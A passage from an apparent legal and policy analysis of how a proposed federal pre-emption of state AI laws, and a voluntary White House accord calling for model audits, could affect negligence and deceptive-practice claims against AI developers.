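A different kind of pre-emption targets state AI regulations. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

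A federal law that suspends state rules on AI development would not necessarily affect ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone, but it could weaken some of them. A victim in California might argue that a developer was negligent because it broke the safety promises that SB 53 requires it to keep. If federal law suspended SB 53, she might be unable to make that argument unless she could rely on the developer's federal safety plan instead.

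So far Congress has not overridden state claims against AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the Great American AI Act was unlikely to pass because some companies and many members of Congress opposed it.

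This uncertainty affects developers' decisions now. A developer planning a 2027 release has to allow for state claims, but it might spend less on preventing them if it expects Congress to block them before any case reaches a jury. A clear promise to preserve claims for injuries that happen before a new law takes effect would remove that incentive.

### Audits under the White House Accord

The White House has asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The document calls for "layers of controls and audits", and Trump described it as "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing the next day that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

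The Accord offers no immunity, but either side in a lawsuit could use an audit as evidence, just as it could use METR's reports. If most leading developers have their models audited, juries may come to see releasing an unaudited model as careless, even for a developer that never signed the Accord.

A company would not break any law merely by signing the Accord and skipping the audits. But if it had told customers that outsiders were checking its models, those customers could accuse it of deception. Ohm named the federal ban on deceptive business practices as one existing basis for holding AI companies responsible. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that ban, so customers would have to sue under similar state laws.
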